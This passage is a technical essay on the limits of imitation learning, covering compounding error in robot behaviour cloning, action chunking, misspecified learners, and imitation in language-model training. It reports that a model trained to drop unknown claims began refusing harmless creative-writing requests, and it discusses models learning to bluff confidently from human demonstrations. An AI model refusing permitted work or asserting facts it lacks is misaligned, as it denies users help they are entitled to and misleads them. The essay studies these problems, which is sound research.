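Even this is not enough. The theorem concerns simple imitators, whose command depends only on the current state and changes smoothly with it, and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. It describes a family of problems in which the system is stable both when left alone and when the expert controls it. A learner can reduce its copying error on the expert's data to some small $\varepsilon_n$. But when a simple imitator acts for itself, its error in at least one of these problems is at least

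$$c \cdot \min\{\,1.05^{H}\varepsilon_n,\; 1/(ML^2)\,\},$$

where $c$ is a constant, $L$ limits how steeply the policy may respond to the state and $M$ how sharply that response may bend. An error that starts at 1 mm and grows by 5% a step reaches 13 cm after 100 steps. The second term caps the growth, and the cap is lower for policies that are allowed to respond more sharply.

### Two systems with the same recordings

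The proof constructs two systems whose recordings look alike but which need opposite corrections. They are like a boat with a tiller and a boat with a steering wheel. Pushing a tiller to the left turns the boat to the right, the reverse of a steering wheel. Someone who has only seen recordings of boats going straight can't tell which kind of steering their own boat has, and if they guess wrong, each correction takes them further off course.

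In the actual construction, the state has a forward part and a sideways part $x$, and the demonstrations cover only the forward part. Both systems are stable without any commands. In system A, $x$ would grow by itself, but a link between the two parts prevents this. The expert's forward commands cancel the link, which is harmless for the expert because it also corrects $x$ directly. A learner that copies the forward commands cancels the link too, but it can't learn from the demonstrations how to correct $x$.

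Let $a$ be the strength of the learner's response to a small sideways error. Because the policy is smooth, one number describes the response well near $x = 0$. With a typical setting of the construction's parameters, each step then multiplies the sideways error by

$$|1.2 + a| \ \text{ in system A}, \qquad |a - 0.95| \ \text{ in system B}.$$

The error shrinks in system A only if $a$ is between −2.2 and −0.2, and in system B only if $a$ is between −0.05 and 1.95, so no value of $a$ works for both. With the best compromise, $a = -0.125$, the error grows by 7.5% a step in both systems.

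The construction begins half the runs in another region, where the learner has to estimate a curve from limited data. Its estimate is slightly off, which pushes it sideways, and the error starts to grow.

A policy that did nothing would be safe in both systems, but it wouldn't copy the expert. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a problem of this kind, random commands led to smaller errors than any policy learned from demonstrations. Plain behaviour cloning also got worse at the task during training while its error on held-out demonstrations kept falling, so a developer who watched only that error would have thought training was going well.

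The theorem covers any method that learns only from the expert's recordings and returns a simple policy, including reinforcement learning on those recordings with known rewards. The learner doesn't know how the system responds away from the expert's path. Adding rewards to recordings that never leave that path doesn't supply this information, but a few trials on the real system might. So the theorem doesn't show that motor control needs rewards.

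The problem is worse in systems that are unstable when left alone. The error can double at every step, so an error of 1 mm can grow to over a metre after ten steps. If the learner has only the expert's ordinary runs, no choice of policy prevents this growth in the worst case.

### Ways out

Each known escape breaks one of the theorem's assumptions. Several work on a toy version of the tiller problem,

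$$x_{t+1} = \pm\rho\, x_t + u_t, \qquad \rho > 1,$$

where the learner doesn't know the sign. A policy with a memory can try a command, see what happens and work out the sign. A policy that simply alternates between $u = \rho x$ and $u = -\rho x$ also succeeds, because one of the two cancels the error completely.

Randomness works too, if its size depends on the state. A policy that picks between the two commands with equal probability has a 50% chance of removing the error at each step. The chance that it guesses wrong ten times in a row is about one in a thousand, although the error is then very large. *Diffusion policies*, which turn random noise into a command in many small steps, can produce this kind of randomness. In the simulation, one of them did better than plain behaviour cloning. Simchowitz and colleagues regard this evidence as preliminary, and they prove that a broad class of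 random policies still loses some performance on the hard problem.

A more common technique is *action chunking*, in which the policy observes the system once and then carries out several commands before observing it again. This leaves fewer chances to correct mistakes, which can help in the two-system example because the corrections cause the growth. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that sufficiently long chunks remove the exponential growth if the system is stable when left alone. The learner's error over the whole run is then at most its copying error times a constant that doesn't depend on the horizon.

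Chunk length matters because each new observation can amplify a deviation, while the system itself shrinks the deviation at every step. Suppose each observation can triple a deviation and the system removes 10% of it per step. With chunks of ten steps, a deviation ends each cycle about 5% larger ($3 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 1.05$), and with chunks of eleven, about 6% smaller. The chunk length needed grows only with the logarithm of the amplification. The learner must also carry out the whole chunk, because if it predicts eleven commands and uses only the first, it still reacts at every step.

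Many robot arms meet the stability condition because engineers build them with a fast low-level controller. The policy outputs a target position for the hand, and the controller moves the hand there and suppresses disturbances on the way. Zhang and colleagues found that carrying out longer chunks of actions greatly raised the success rate on a simulated task of hanging up a tool. On a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking severely hurt performance.

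For systems like the running robot, the remedy is better data. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth in errors if the expert's runs spread out enough around their usual path and the expert can steady the system. To produce this spread, Zhang and colleagues propose adding random noise to the commands the machine carries out, but recording the commands the expert intended. The recordings then show the expert correcting small disturbances. About half the demonstrations should be free of noise, so that the learner also trains on the normal path.

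With this mixture, the upper bound on the imitator's error grows only linearly with the horizon, for a given copying error. In simulated running tasks, the mixture worked about as well as DAgger, although the expert never saw what the learner did. When the team recorded the noisy commands instead of the intended ones, the imitator performed very poorly if the noise was large.

Developers can also make the actions discrete by dividing each command's range into bins, so that a robot policy predicts tokens as a language model does. Binning alone doesn't remove the problem, because the rounding error can grow just as a copying error can. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, proved that this rounding error grows at most polynomially if the system is stable and nearby states lead to nearly the same probabilities for each action. They also showed that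 the error can still grow exponentially if that condition on probabilities is relaxed to ordinary smoothness.

Chunks, diffusion policies, noise and bins all leave the training objective purely imitative. If Hubinger is right that imitation won't be competitive for fine motor control, these theorems don't explain why, but they show that developers may need more than recordings of successful attempts to teach such control by imitation.

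### A walking robot with no horizon penalty

One experiment seems to contradict all this. Foster and colleagues also trained imitators on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure controlled by six continuous motor commands. The gap between imitator and expert barely changed as they varied the length of the walk from 50 to 500 steps. If errors had grown by 5% a step, an early error would have been multiplied by tens of billions over 500 steps, so errors can't have compounded like that here.

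There is no logical conflict, because the theorem for continuous actions shows only that some systems are bad. The walker also differs from the constructed systems in ways that probably help. Walking is repetitive, so a long demonstration contains many slightly different versions of the same stride. This is close to the spread-out data that make copying safe, whereas the expert in the constructed systems never strays sideways.

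The reward also doesn't require following the expert's path closely. The walker earns points for moving to the right and staying upright, so an imitator half a stride behind the expert loses almost nothing, whereas the theorem's example measures error as distance from the expert's path. Finally, the imitator had the same small network design as the expert and could in principle match it exactly. These explanations are inferences, and the experiment didn't test them separately.

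Zhang and colleagues found that noise during demonstrations clearly improved imitators of a simulated runner from the same family of tasks. So compounding error can affect legged robots too. With enough varied data, though, an imitator probably copies the expert's balance corrections well enough to keep its remaining errors small.

### Does chunking work for the reason the theory gives?

Two studies from 2026 checked the explanation of action chunking against simulated robot arms, and both complicate it.

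*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compares chunking with a *delayed policy*, which chooses a new command at every step but bases it on what the robot saw several steps earlier. The delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary policy, so if chunking helped by reducing the number of decisions, a delay shouldn't help. On a benchmark of 90 tasks, the ordinary policy succeeded 68.9% of the time, chunking 89.2% and the delayed policy 94.0%.

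They argue that an older observation contains less accumulated error, and prove this for systems in which a deviation neither fades nor grows by itself. An ordinary policy may react to a deviation by adding another of the same size, so the total can double at each step and reach $2^H$ times its original size after $H$ steps. With a delay or a chunk of $k$ steps, the bound is about $(k+1)^{H/k}$. For 100 steps and $k = 10$, that is roughly $10^{10}$ instead of $10^{30}$. Both numbers are unrealistically large for a real robot, but the comparison shows that delay alone can account for the improvement.

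Human habits also help explain why chunking works. In one task, the demonstrators reached a drawer handle, paused for several steps and then pulled. A policy that receives only the current observation has no record of how long it has waited, so it has to start pulling at a random moment. A chunk can contain the whole pause. Habits can't be the whole explanation, because chunking also helped on tasks where they hardly mattered, and in Zhang and colleagues' tool-hanging experiment, where the demonstrator was a program without memory.

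Delay didn't fully explain chunking's advantage either. On a tool-hanging task with human demonstrations, the ordinary policy succeeded 28.0% of the time, the delayed policy 51.6% and chunking 75.2%. Choosing a random delay at each step raised the delayed policy's success rate to 71.8%. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that chunking also helps because the policy learns to predict each action from many different moments, much as an average of several forecasts tends to be more accurate than a single one.

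In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested whether errors fade while a chunk of actions is carried out. Goyal added a small error, matched in size to a trained policy's typical mistakes, to one command at many points in twelve simulated tasks and measured the deviation over the next steps. Most measurements were too small or too uncertain to classify. Among the rest, deviations grew more often than they shrank. In demonstrations of one task requiring precision, the median growth rate was about 1.7% a step, which would enlarge a deviation by half over the 24 steps measured. Growth was usually fastest at the start, so extending that rate to a whole task would overstate how large the deviation becomes.

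These measurements cast doubt on the assumption that a robot arm steadily reduces errors during a chunk, at least over a few dozen steps. The design of the low-level controller may matter somewhat, since *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) derives how the controller's settings affect the growth of copying errors. Looking again at every step didn't solve the problem in Goyal's tests, because the trained policy's new decisions seldom turned clear error growth into clear shrinkage. Goyal therefore recommends training policies on disturbed situations they must recover from, instead of expecting them to learn recovery from ordinary demonstrations.

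## What happens when the learner cannot do, or cannot see, what its teacher can?

Foster and colleagues' guarantee for long tasks assumes that the learner can reproduce the expert exactly. Often it can't, because its arm is slower, its network is too small, or the expert knows something that the recordings leave out. More recordings of the same kind don't solve any of these problems, so it matters what a learner does when it can only copy the expert inexactly.

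### A robot that learns to fail

Christiano gives an example in Arbital's *Against mimicry* in which a person stacks some blocks in about three seconds and succeeds in 95% of trials. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot learning from these trials needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in nearly the same way as the person.

We would want this robot to stack slowly. But the person never stacks slowly, so by many measures of similarity the best copy is a robot that fails every time. Suppose the robot fails with probability $q$ and otherwise stacks slowly. If we pick one of its trials and one of the person's at random, they match with probability $0.05q$, which is highest when $q = 1$.

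Maximum likelihood, which is what the logarithmic loss implements, gives the same answer. The robot can't stack quickly, so it gives that outcome some tiny fixed probability $\eta$. Its average surprise at the person's trials is then

$$-0.95\log_2 \eta \;-\; 0.05 \log_2 q.$$

The first term is enormous, but it doesn't depend on $q$. Training can reduce only the second term, and it does so by making the robot fail more often. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, differs from this loss only by a constant. The divergence in the other direction, computed from the robot's trials, is 4.3 bits if the robot always fails and infinite if it ever stacks slowly, because the person never stacks slowly.

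Both versions of the KL divergence lead to the same rule. If $F$ is the set of things the robot can do and $p(a)$ is how often the person does $a$, the best copy is

$$\pi(a) = \frac{p(a)}{\sum_{b \in F} p(b)} \quad \text{for } a \in F.$$

The robot leaves out the behaviors it can't perform and produces the rest in the same proportions as the person did. If the person stacked slowly in 1% of trials, failed in 5%, and stacked in a way the robot can't copy in the other 94%, the robot would fail five times out of six.

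An inexact copy of a movement can also fail. For example, a gripper that follows a recorded path to within a centimetre may close just in front of the glass it was meant to grasp.

This matters to Christiano because a copycat AI is attractive in that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". An inexact copy doesn't guarantee this, and the block-stacker shows that we wouldn't want it to, since the useful robot does something its teacher never did. Christiano's fallback was to maximise something, such as a rater's score, instead of imitating, which is the idea behind approval-based amplification.

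### Inexact copies of long answers

For text, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, worked out how much misspecification costs as answers get longer. They compare two writers, $P$ and $Q$, by the squared Hellinger distance between their whole answers $y$,

$$D^2(P,Q) = \sum_y \left(\sqrt{P(y)} - \sqrt{Q(y)}\right)^2.$$

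It is 0 if both give every answer equally often and 2 if they never give the same answer. Let $P^\star$ be the teacher and $P_\pi$ the writer that results from policy $\pi$. A training method that returns $\hat\pi$ has *approximation factor* $C$ if

$$D^2(P_{\hat\pi}, P^\star) \;\le\; C \cdot \min_{\pi \in \Pi} D^2(P_\pi, P^\star) + \varepsilon_n,$$

where $\varepsilon_n$ vanishes as the data grow. If the learner can represent the teacher exactly, the minimum is zero and $C$ is irrelevant. If it can't, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that $C$ for ordinary next-token training can grow in proportion to the length $H$. When the best available policy is at distance 0.0001, training on 1,000-token answers may return one at a distance of around 0.1, however much data it uses.

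Suppose, for example, that a teacher writes 1,000-token answers in an ordinary style, except for one answer in 10,000, which is in an odd style. Policy A copies the ordinary answers perfectly but can't produce the odd ones, so it incurs 10 bits of extra surprise on each odd token. That adds up to 10,000 bits per odd answer, or one bit per answer on average. Policy B can write in the odd style but is slightly off everywhere, which adds 0.0005 bits per token, or half a bit per answer.

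Next-token training therefore selects B, even though A's answers are almost indistinguishable from the teacher's. A's squared distance from the teacher is 0.0001, while B's small deviations can add up to about 0.17 over a whole answer.

In principle, the remedy is to limit how much any one answer can count. The *ρ-estimator*, a method from statistics, compares policies on whole answers using a score between −1 and 1, so a single odd answer can't outweigh thousands of good ones. Rohatgi and colleagues show that it keeps $C$ constant however long the answers are. But it has to find the policy that does best against its strongest rival, which is impractical for large networks.

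They also prove that, even for a simple class of text models, no efficient algorithm can keep $C$ constant or let it grow only very slowly with length, unless a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard turns out to be easy. But if the vocabulary has only two tokens, learning the text in chunks of $K$ tokens lowers $C$ to roughly $H/K$, though the computation rises steeply with $K$.

These are worst-case results, and some are milder than they sound. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a broad family of objectives that sum a loss over tokens has a factor proportional to $H$, but in the example they use to prove it, the best policy's distance is only $2^{-H}$, so even $H$ times that is negligible for a long answer. The hardness result also doesn't cover a learner that receives the teacher's probability for each token, which a model can supply when it is being distilled but a human demonstrator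 can't.

### A bigger learner or a simpler teacher

A larger model can represent more teachers, so training one shrinks the gap between learner and teacher when the limit is the size of the network. It doesn't help when the limit is physical, such as the speed of a robot's arm. In imitative amplification, the gap may remain because enlarging the learner, M, also makes its teacher, Amp(M), more capable.

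Alternatively, the teacher can adapt to the learner. Christiano describes a three-player game for this in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. Hugh is the human, Arthur is the learner, and Eva is a second AI system that guesses which of them made each attempt. Arthur trains to pass for Hugh. Hugh must always complete the task but otherwise tries to pass for Arthur.

In the block example, Eva soon learns that a stack built in three seconds is Hugh's, so Hugh slows down to ten. Arthur can now match him by stacking slowly. Failing no longer helps Arthur pass for Hugh, because Hugh never fails and Eva can recognise a collapsed pile.

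Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* applies the idea to a video game. The human player sometimes collects a star, which the learner can't learn to do, and Eva decides that whoever collects stars is human. A learner trained to pass as human then chases stars and may end up with very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score in other ways. Once the human stops collecting stars, Eva has to look for some other difference, and the learner has a chance to copy play that is within its abilities.

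The method can only produce behavior within what Christiano calls the "intersection" of the two players' abilities. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, they share no way of moving, so the method can't produce movement at all. Hugh also needs to understand how Eva tells him from Arthur, which is easy with stars but harder when she relies on a thousand small features of a paragraph. Christiano suggests that AI assistants could help. He also notes that researchers already meet their learners halfway informally, by choosing tasks and techniques that current systems can copy.

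In imitative amplification, the human could look for the right level of difficulty by trial and error, as a schoolteacher does. The human would write harder answers until M stops learning, then return to easier ones and try another way of doing the task. Training remains purely imitative, but progress slows because an answer simple enough for M to copy usually improves less on what M could already do.

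### Copying someone who knows more

A learner with all of its teacher's abilities can still go wrong if it lacks the teacher's information. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The recordings that the learner imitates show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

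A learner that fits these recordings perfectly opens each box half the time, and whichever it opens, it predicts a prize. Write $\theta$ for the box with the prize and $a$ for the box opened. In the recordings $P(\theta = a \mid a) = 1$, because the expert's choice depended on $\theta$. The learner's own choice is a coin flip, so the correct probability is

$$P(\theta = a \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(\theta = a) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

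where $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an action taken without knowledge of $\theta$. Ortega and colleagues call the learner's error a *self-delusion*, since it treats its own action as evidence about the world. This differs from causal confusion, a problem best known from driving, in which a learner relies on the wrong cue among those it can see.

Over many steps, the error can reinforce itself. In another of their examples, an expert knows which of five slot machines is best, plays it 60% of the time and plays each of the others 10% of the time. The best machine pays out on 75% of plays and the others on 25%. Suppose an imitator, which starts by giving each machine a 20% chance of being best, plays machine 3 and loses. If it treats that play as the expert's, the new probability that machine 3 is best is

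$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6 \times 0.25}{0.2 \times 0.6 \times 0.25 + 0.8 \times 0.1 \times 0.75} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

Losing has made the imitator *more* confident in machine 3. If it had counted only the result as evidence, and not its own choice, the probability would have fallen to about 8%. Ortega and colleagues show three simulated runs for each kind of imitator. Those that counted their own plays as evidence mostly stuck to a bad machine in two of the three runs, while those that ignored their own plays settled on the best machine in all three.

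A bigger network or more recordings won't help, because the learner already predicts the recordings as well as anyone could without knowing $\theta$. Coached copying helps because an expert who knows the best machine says what they would play at each point in the learner's own attempt, which shows the learner that its earlier plays don't predict the expert's answer. Ortega and colleagues regard the problem as open when only recordings are available, unless the developer can make assumptions about what the expert knew. The problem matters less when the learner's observations soon reveal the hidden fact.

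In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024), Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues tested another remedy on a simulated padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the correct settings of the other five varied. The recorded experts always knew the full code, so the learner predicted that the lock would open once it had set the last switches, whatever it had set them to.

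The team then trained the learner on its own attempts, with failures marked. A measure of the delusion fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but the learner's success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because the extra training corrected its predictions but did not give it the code. This remedy also goes slightly beyond pure imitation, since the training data showed whether the learner's attempts had worked.

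### Do language models learn to bluff from people who knew?

Writers usually know things that their text doesn't show. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that is unsure who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The name is now part of the text the model is continuing. Human writers have usually checked a name like this before writing it, so the model goes on as if Maxwell were the author.

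Training on human answers could turn such guessing into a habit. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, credit a version of this argument to a 2023 talk by the AI researcher John Schulman. Suppose a demonstration gives the birth year of a minor painter the model has no information about. The writer knew the year and stated it. The model can't do the same, but it can learn to put a plausible year where a year belongs.

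Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model and a set of human-written answers. They split each answer into separate claims and asked the untrained model several questions about each one, to see whether it could consistently recall the fact. Then they trained three versions of the model on the same questions, changing only which of the factual claims they left in the answers. Each version also saw the same number of refusals, 302. Afterwards, each wrote biographies of 500 people:

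| Claims in the training answers | Refusals | Correct claims | Share of claims correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All known to the model | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| Half known | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| None known | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The number of refusals in training was the same, so it can't explain why one version refused so much more often. A likely explanation is that when every answer contained only facts the model knew, the refusals began where its knowledge ended, and it could learn to refuse at that point. Answers full of unknown facts removed that pattern. The half-known version did barely better than the version with no known claims, which suggests that a moderate amount of unfamiliar material is enough to keep the model from learning when to refuse.

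Becker and colleagues also compared ordinary copying with their full method, in which another model removes unknown claims from the training answers. The full method raised the share of correct claims in biographies from 36% to 56%, but it halved the number of correct claims, and the model began to refuse some harmless creative-writing requests.

Kaplan and colleagues argue for a different mechanism. They trained a small model on a mix of questions it could already answer and questions it couldn't. As it learned the new facts, its accuracy on other facts it had known before fell by about 15 percentage points, but there was no such fall when the new facts were left out of the training.

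To find out why, they taught the model that made-up locations were in real countries. Some locations had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the harm came from a general habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds of name should have lowered accuracy on real places about equally. With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered it by 39 points and the codes by at most 4.

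Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly overwrite old ones stored in a similar form. In their main experiment, adding a loss that kept the model's outputs close to those of an earlier copy cut the damage from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned the new facts.

This result is weaker evidence against the bluffing argument than it seems, because Kaplan and colleagues measure forgetting. They count wrong answers to questions the model used to get right. Bluffing is about questions the model could never answer, and the refusals in Becker and colleagues' experiment are better evidence about those. The codes may also be too easy to tell apart from real names. A model could learn to answer confidently about anything that begins with "Loc_" without changing how it treats real cities.

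Both mechanisms probably operate, and there may be others. *PRISM* (2026) cites work in which training on facts that a model has stored only weakly led it to give generic, plausible answers even when it had the right one. In all these explanations, the damage comes from demonstrations that go beyond what the learner has reliably learned.

Imitative amplification can produce demonstrations that depend on information M lacks whenever the human adds private knowledge to M's help. Suppose a human comparing two transit designs remembers that one route floods every spring and writes this in the answer. If M has no access to data on the floods, it may learn to mention equally specific hazards in cities it has no information about. The human could leave out such facts, which would make the answer worse, or include their source in the question, so that M learns to use evidence it is given.

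## How far does imitation alone go in language?

Language is the best-known success of learning by imitation. In the first stage of training, called *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next token in text that people have written. Developers then usually train the model on example answers, which is also imitation. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that both stages rely mainly on next-token prediction.

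### Why text is easy to copy

Foster and colleagues point out that next-token prediction is behaviour cloning in which the only effect of an action is to add a token to the text. Adding the word "however" produces exactly the old text followed by "however", whereas the result of a robot pushing a cup also depends on friction and gravity.

This also makes the finished text a record of the writer's actions, and every token on a web page is an action the model could have taken itself. A video of someone making espresso, by contrast, shows their hands moving but doesn't contain the motor commands that would make a robot's arms do the same.

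Writers often put part of their reasoning into the text. Someone who explains on a forum why a program crashes will usually go through several possible causes, and a model that imitates the explanation has to predict those steps as well as the conclusion. The text still leaves out some of the writer's process, such as the sentences they deleted and the books they consulted.

The supply of text is also enormous. Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, was trained on 1.4 trillion words, according to BabyLM, a research challenge on learning language from small amounts of text. If ordinary text contains about one bit of surprise per token, as Thinking Machines Lab estimates, a trillion tokens contain about a trillion bits. Getting as many bits from a pass-or-fail reward would take at least a trillion attempts, and in practice far more, because a model with no training on language would fail nearly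 every attempt.

Imitation in language therefore needs many examples, but it is efficient in the sense that those examples are nearly free and no reward could replace them at the start of training.

### How much text does it take?

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) notes that children learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites evidence that children process syntax much as adults do by age five, after hearing about 50 million words. It puts the training data of current models in the trillions of words, and one trillion words is 20,000 times what such a child has heard.

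Needing a large corpus matters little to a developer who can download the text. Imitative amplification trains a model on the answers of a human working with the model's current version. Those answers can't be downloaded, so the method depends more on what a model can learn from a small corpus. BabyLM tests this by limiting entrants' training data to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category.

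The BLiMP test consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The keys to the house are lost" and "The keys to the house is lost". A model scores a point when it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. In Bazin and colleagues' comparison, the best model reached 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% on 100 million. Individual people score about 90%.

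Ten times as much text raised scores by only five points, which suggests that a model picks up much basic grammar early. Rarer constructions are harder. To turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, a speaker has to move "can", the verb of the main clause, not "is", which comes first. Small models did barely better than chance on tests of question formation, and Bazin and colleagues found that more text, up to the 100-million-word limit, did not improve their results.

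Even the 86% overstates what next-token prediction achieves alone, because GPT-BERT, the model that scored it, also trained on filling in hidden words using the text on both sides. The best model in the comparison that trained only on predicting the next token got 75%. The word limits are also less strict than they seem, because a model can read the same corpus many times. Ten passes over 100 million words is a billion words of reading.

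Training on a small corpus also leaves *in-context learning* undeveloped. This is the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, as large language models often can. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) considered testing entrants this way but concluded that the models had seen too little text for it to work reliably. They cite earlier research in which the internal mechanism behind this ability appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

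### Would rewards make a small corpus go further?

The third challenge let entrants use a larger model as a teacher to correct or score the small model's writing. In the winning entry in this category, the small model completed stories, the teacher scored them for coherence, readability and creativity, and RL trained the small model on the scores. It averaged 54.4 on the language tasks, compared with 52.9 for a model trained instead to copy examples of instructions and answers, 55.4 for a plain next-token model, and 63.0 for the best version of GPT-BERT.

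These systems differ in more than their feedback, so the gaps between them don't isolate the effect of the reward. But Charpentier and colleagues conclude that learning from a teacher's feedback is not yet as effective as pretraining on natural text. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports even weaker results for a small model trained on dialogue and then on various rewards. No version scored above 56.4% on BLiMP, against 72.2% for the challenge's baseline. The model already did poorly on these tests before the rewards, and they didn't fix the problem. They did help it track which objects were in which box, where the best version scored 36.0% against the baseline's 28.1%.

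The challenge's organisers have since dropped the teacher category. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announces a category for several languages instead.

### From continuing text to answering questions

A model that has only been pretrained on text writes fluently but responds oddly to requests. OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. It replied with three more story assignments, one of them about a child with an imaginary friend. When they asked about the purpose of a list in a piece of code, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options. Both replies are reasonable continuations, since assignments often come in lists and questions about code often come from tests, but GPT-3 was imitating those documents instead of ones in which the request is answered.

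*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of fixing this. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to users' requests, and GPT-3 learned to copy them. This *supervised* model, which had about 13,000 requests in its training set, was trained by imitation alone.

For the second method, contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to each of about 33,000 requests. A separate *reward model* learned to give each answer $y$ to a request $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ that predicts the rankings, so that

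$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

An answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. RL then trained the supervised model to raise

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the supervised model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the second term. That term penalises the model for making an answer much more likely than the imitator would, so the reward moves the model away from imitation only as far as the gain in score justifies. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

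Among the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to the supervised model's 73% of the time, to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time, and to those of GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt 71% of the time. The supervised model ranked between GPT-3 with examples and InstructGPT. Copying good answers therefore helped considerably, and training on preferences helped further.

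The 73% is an imperfect comparison of imitation and reward. InstructGPT was trained on the supervised model's data plus all the rankings, so some of its advantage may come from the extra human data. The test also measured how much contractors liked the answers, which is what the reward model was trained to predict. But a separate group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, had similar preferences, so InstructGPT hadn't just learned the preferences of the contractors who trained it.

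The choice of demonstrations mattered too. Ouyang and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. These models beat the supervised model only 27% and 30% of the time. The public collections leaned towards tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification, while most of the customers' requests were for writing and ideas.

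### A thousand good answers

If the choice of demonstrations matters more than their number, a small set might be enough. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on 1,000 pairs of requests and answers, without any RL. They chose 750 of the pairs from online forums and how-to sites and wrote most of the others themselves, in a consistent style.

They then showed crowd workers answers to 300 new requests from LIMA and other assistants. The workers liked LIMA's answer at least as well as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65% of cases, and at least as well as GPT-4's in 43%. LIMA also beat a model trained from the same base model on 52,000 demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 of LIMA's answers more closely and judged that 88% met the request and half were excellent.

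"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" explains this with the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis", which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use. The experiment supports the part about style, since 1,000 answers could hardly have taught the model the range of subjects it could discuss. It is weaker evidence that an assistant needs no reinforcement learning (RL). LIMA and the models it was compared with had different base models, so a good base may have made up for the missing RL, and evaluators still preferred GPT-4's answers more often than LIMA's.

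Both teams also found that prediction error was not a reliable guide to the quality of a model's answers. OpenAI's supervised model began to predict held-out demonstrations worse after one pass through the data, but contractors judged that its answers kept improving for several more passes. Zhou and colleagues chose the final version of LIMA by hand for this reason. The opposite happened with simulated robots, whose copying error fell while their performance got worse. In both language and robotics, developers have to look at what the imitator does to know whether training is working.

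### Copying ChatGPT's style without its knowledge

Human ratings can also mislead. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to copy ChatGPT's answers, using up to 150 million tokens of conversations users had posted online. On 255 test requests, crowd workers judged about 70% of the copies' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

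The copies did much worse when the team checked their facts. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, ChatGPT scored 31 and the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before it was trained to imitate ChatGPT. Training on ChatGPT's conversations lowered its score to 15. But the copies matched ChatGPT's style almost perfectly. When ChatGPT answered a request with a list, the copy also gave a list 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. Nearly all the copies' answers had an authoritative tone, whether or not they were right.

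Putting the preference tests side by side shows how little such ratings reveal about ability:

| Imitator | Compared with | Imitator's answer preferred or tied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 trained on demonstrations, 175 billion parameters (Ouyang and colleagues) | InstructGPT | about 27% |
| LIMA, 65 billion (Zhou and colleagues) | GPT-4 | 43% |
| LIMA | Claude (2023) | 46% |
| LIMA | Bard | 58% |
| LIMA | DaVinci003 | 65% |
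| Copies of ChatGPT, up to 13 billion (Gudibande and colleagues) | ChatGPT | about 70% |

The smallest models have the best figure, but no one would conclude that they were the most capable. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the raters, requests and comparison models varied between studies. Confident, well-organised answers please readers who don't check them. This is also a reason to be less confident in LIMA's results, which rest mostly on the same kind of rating.

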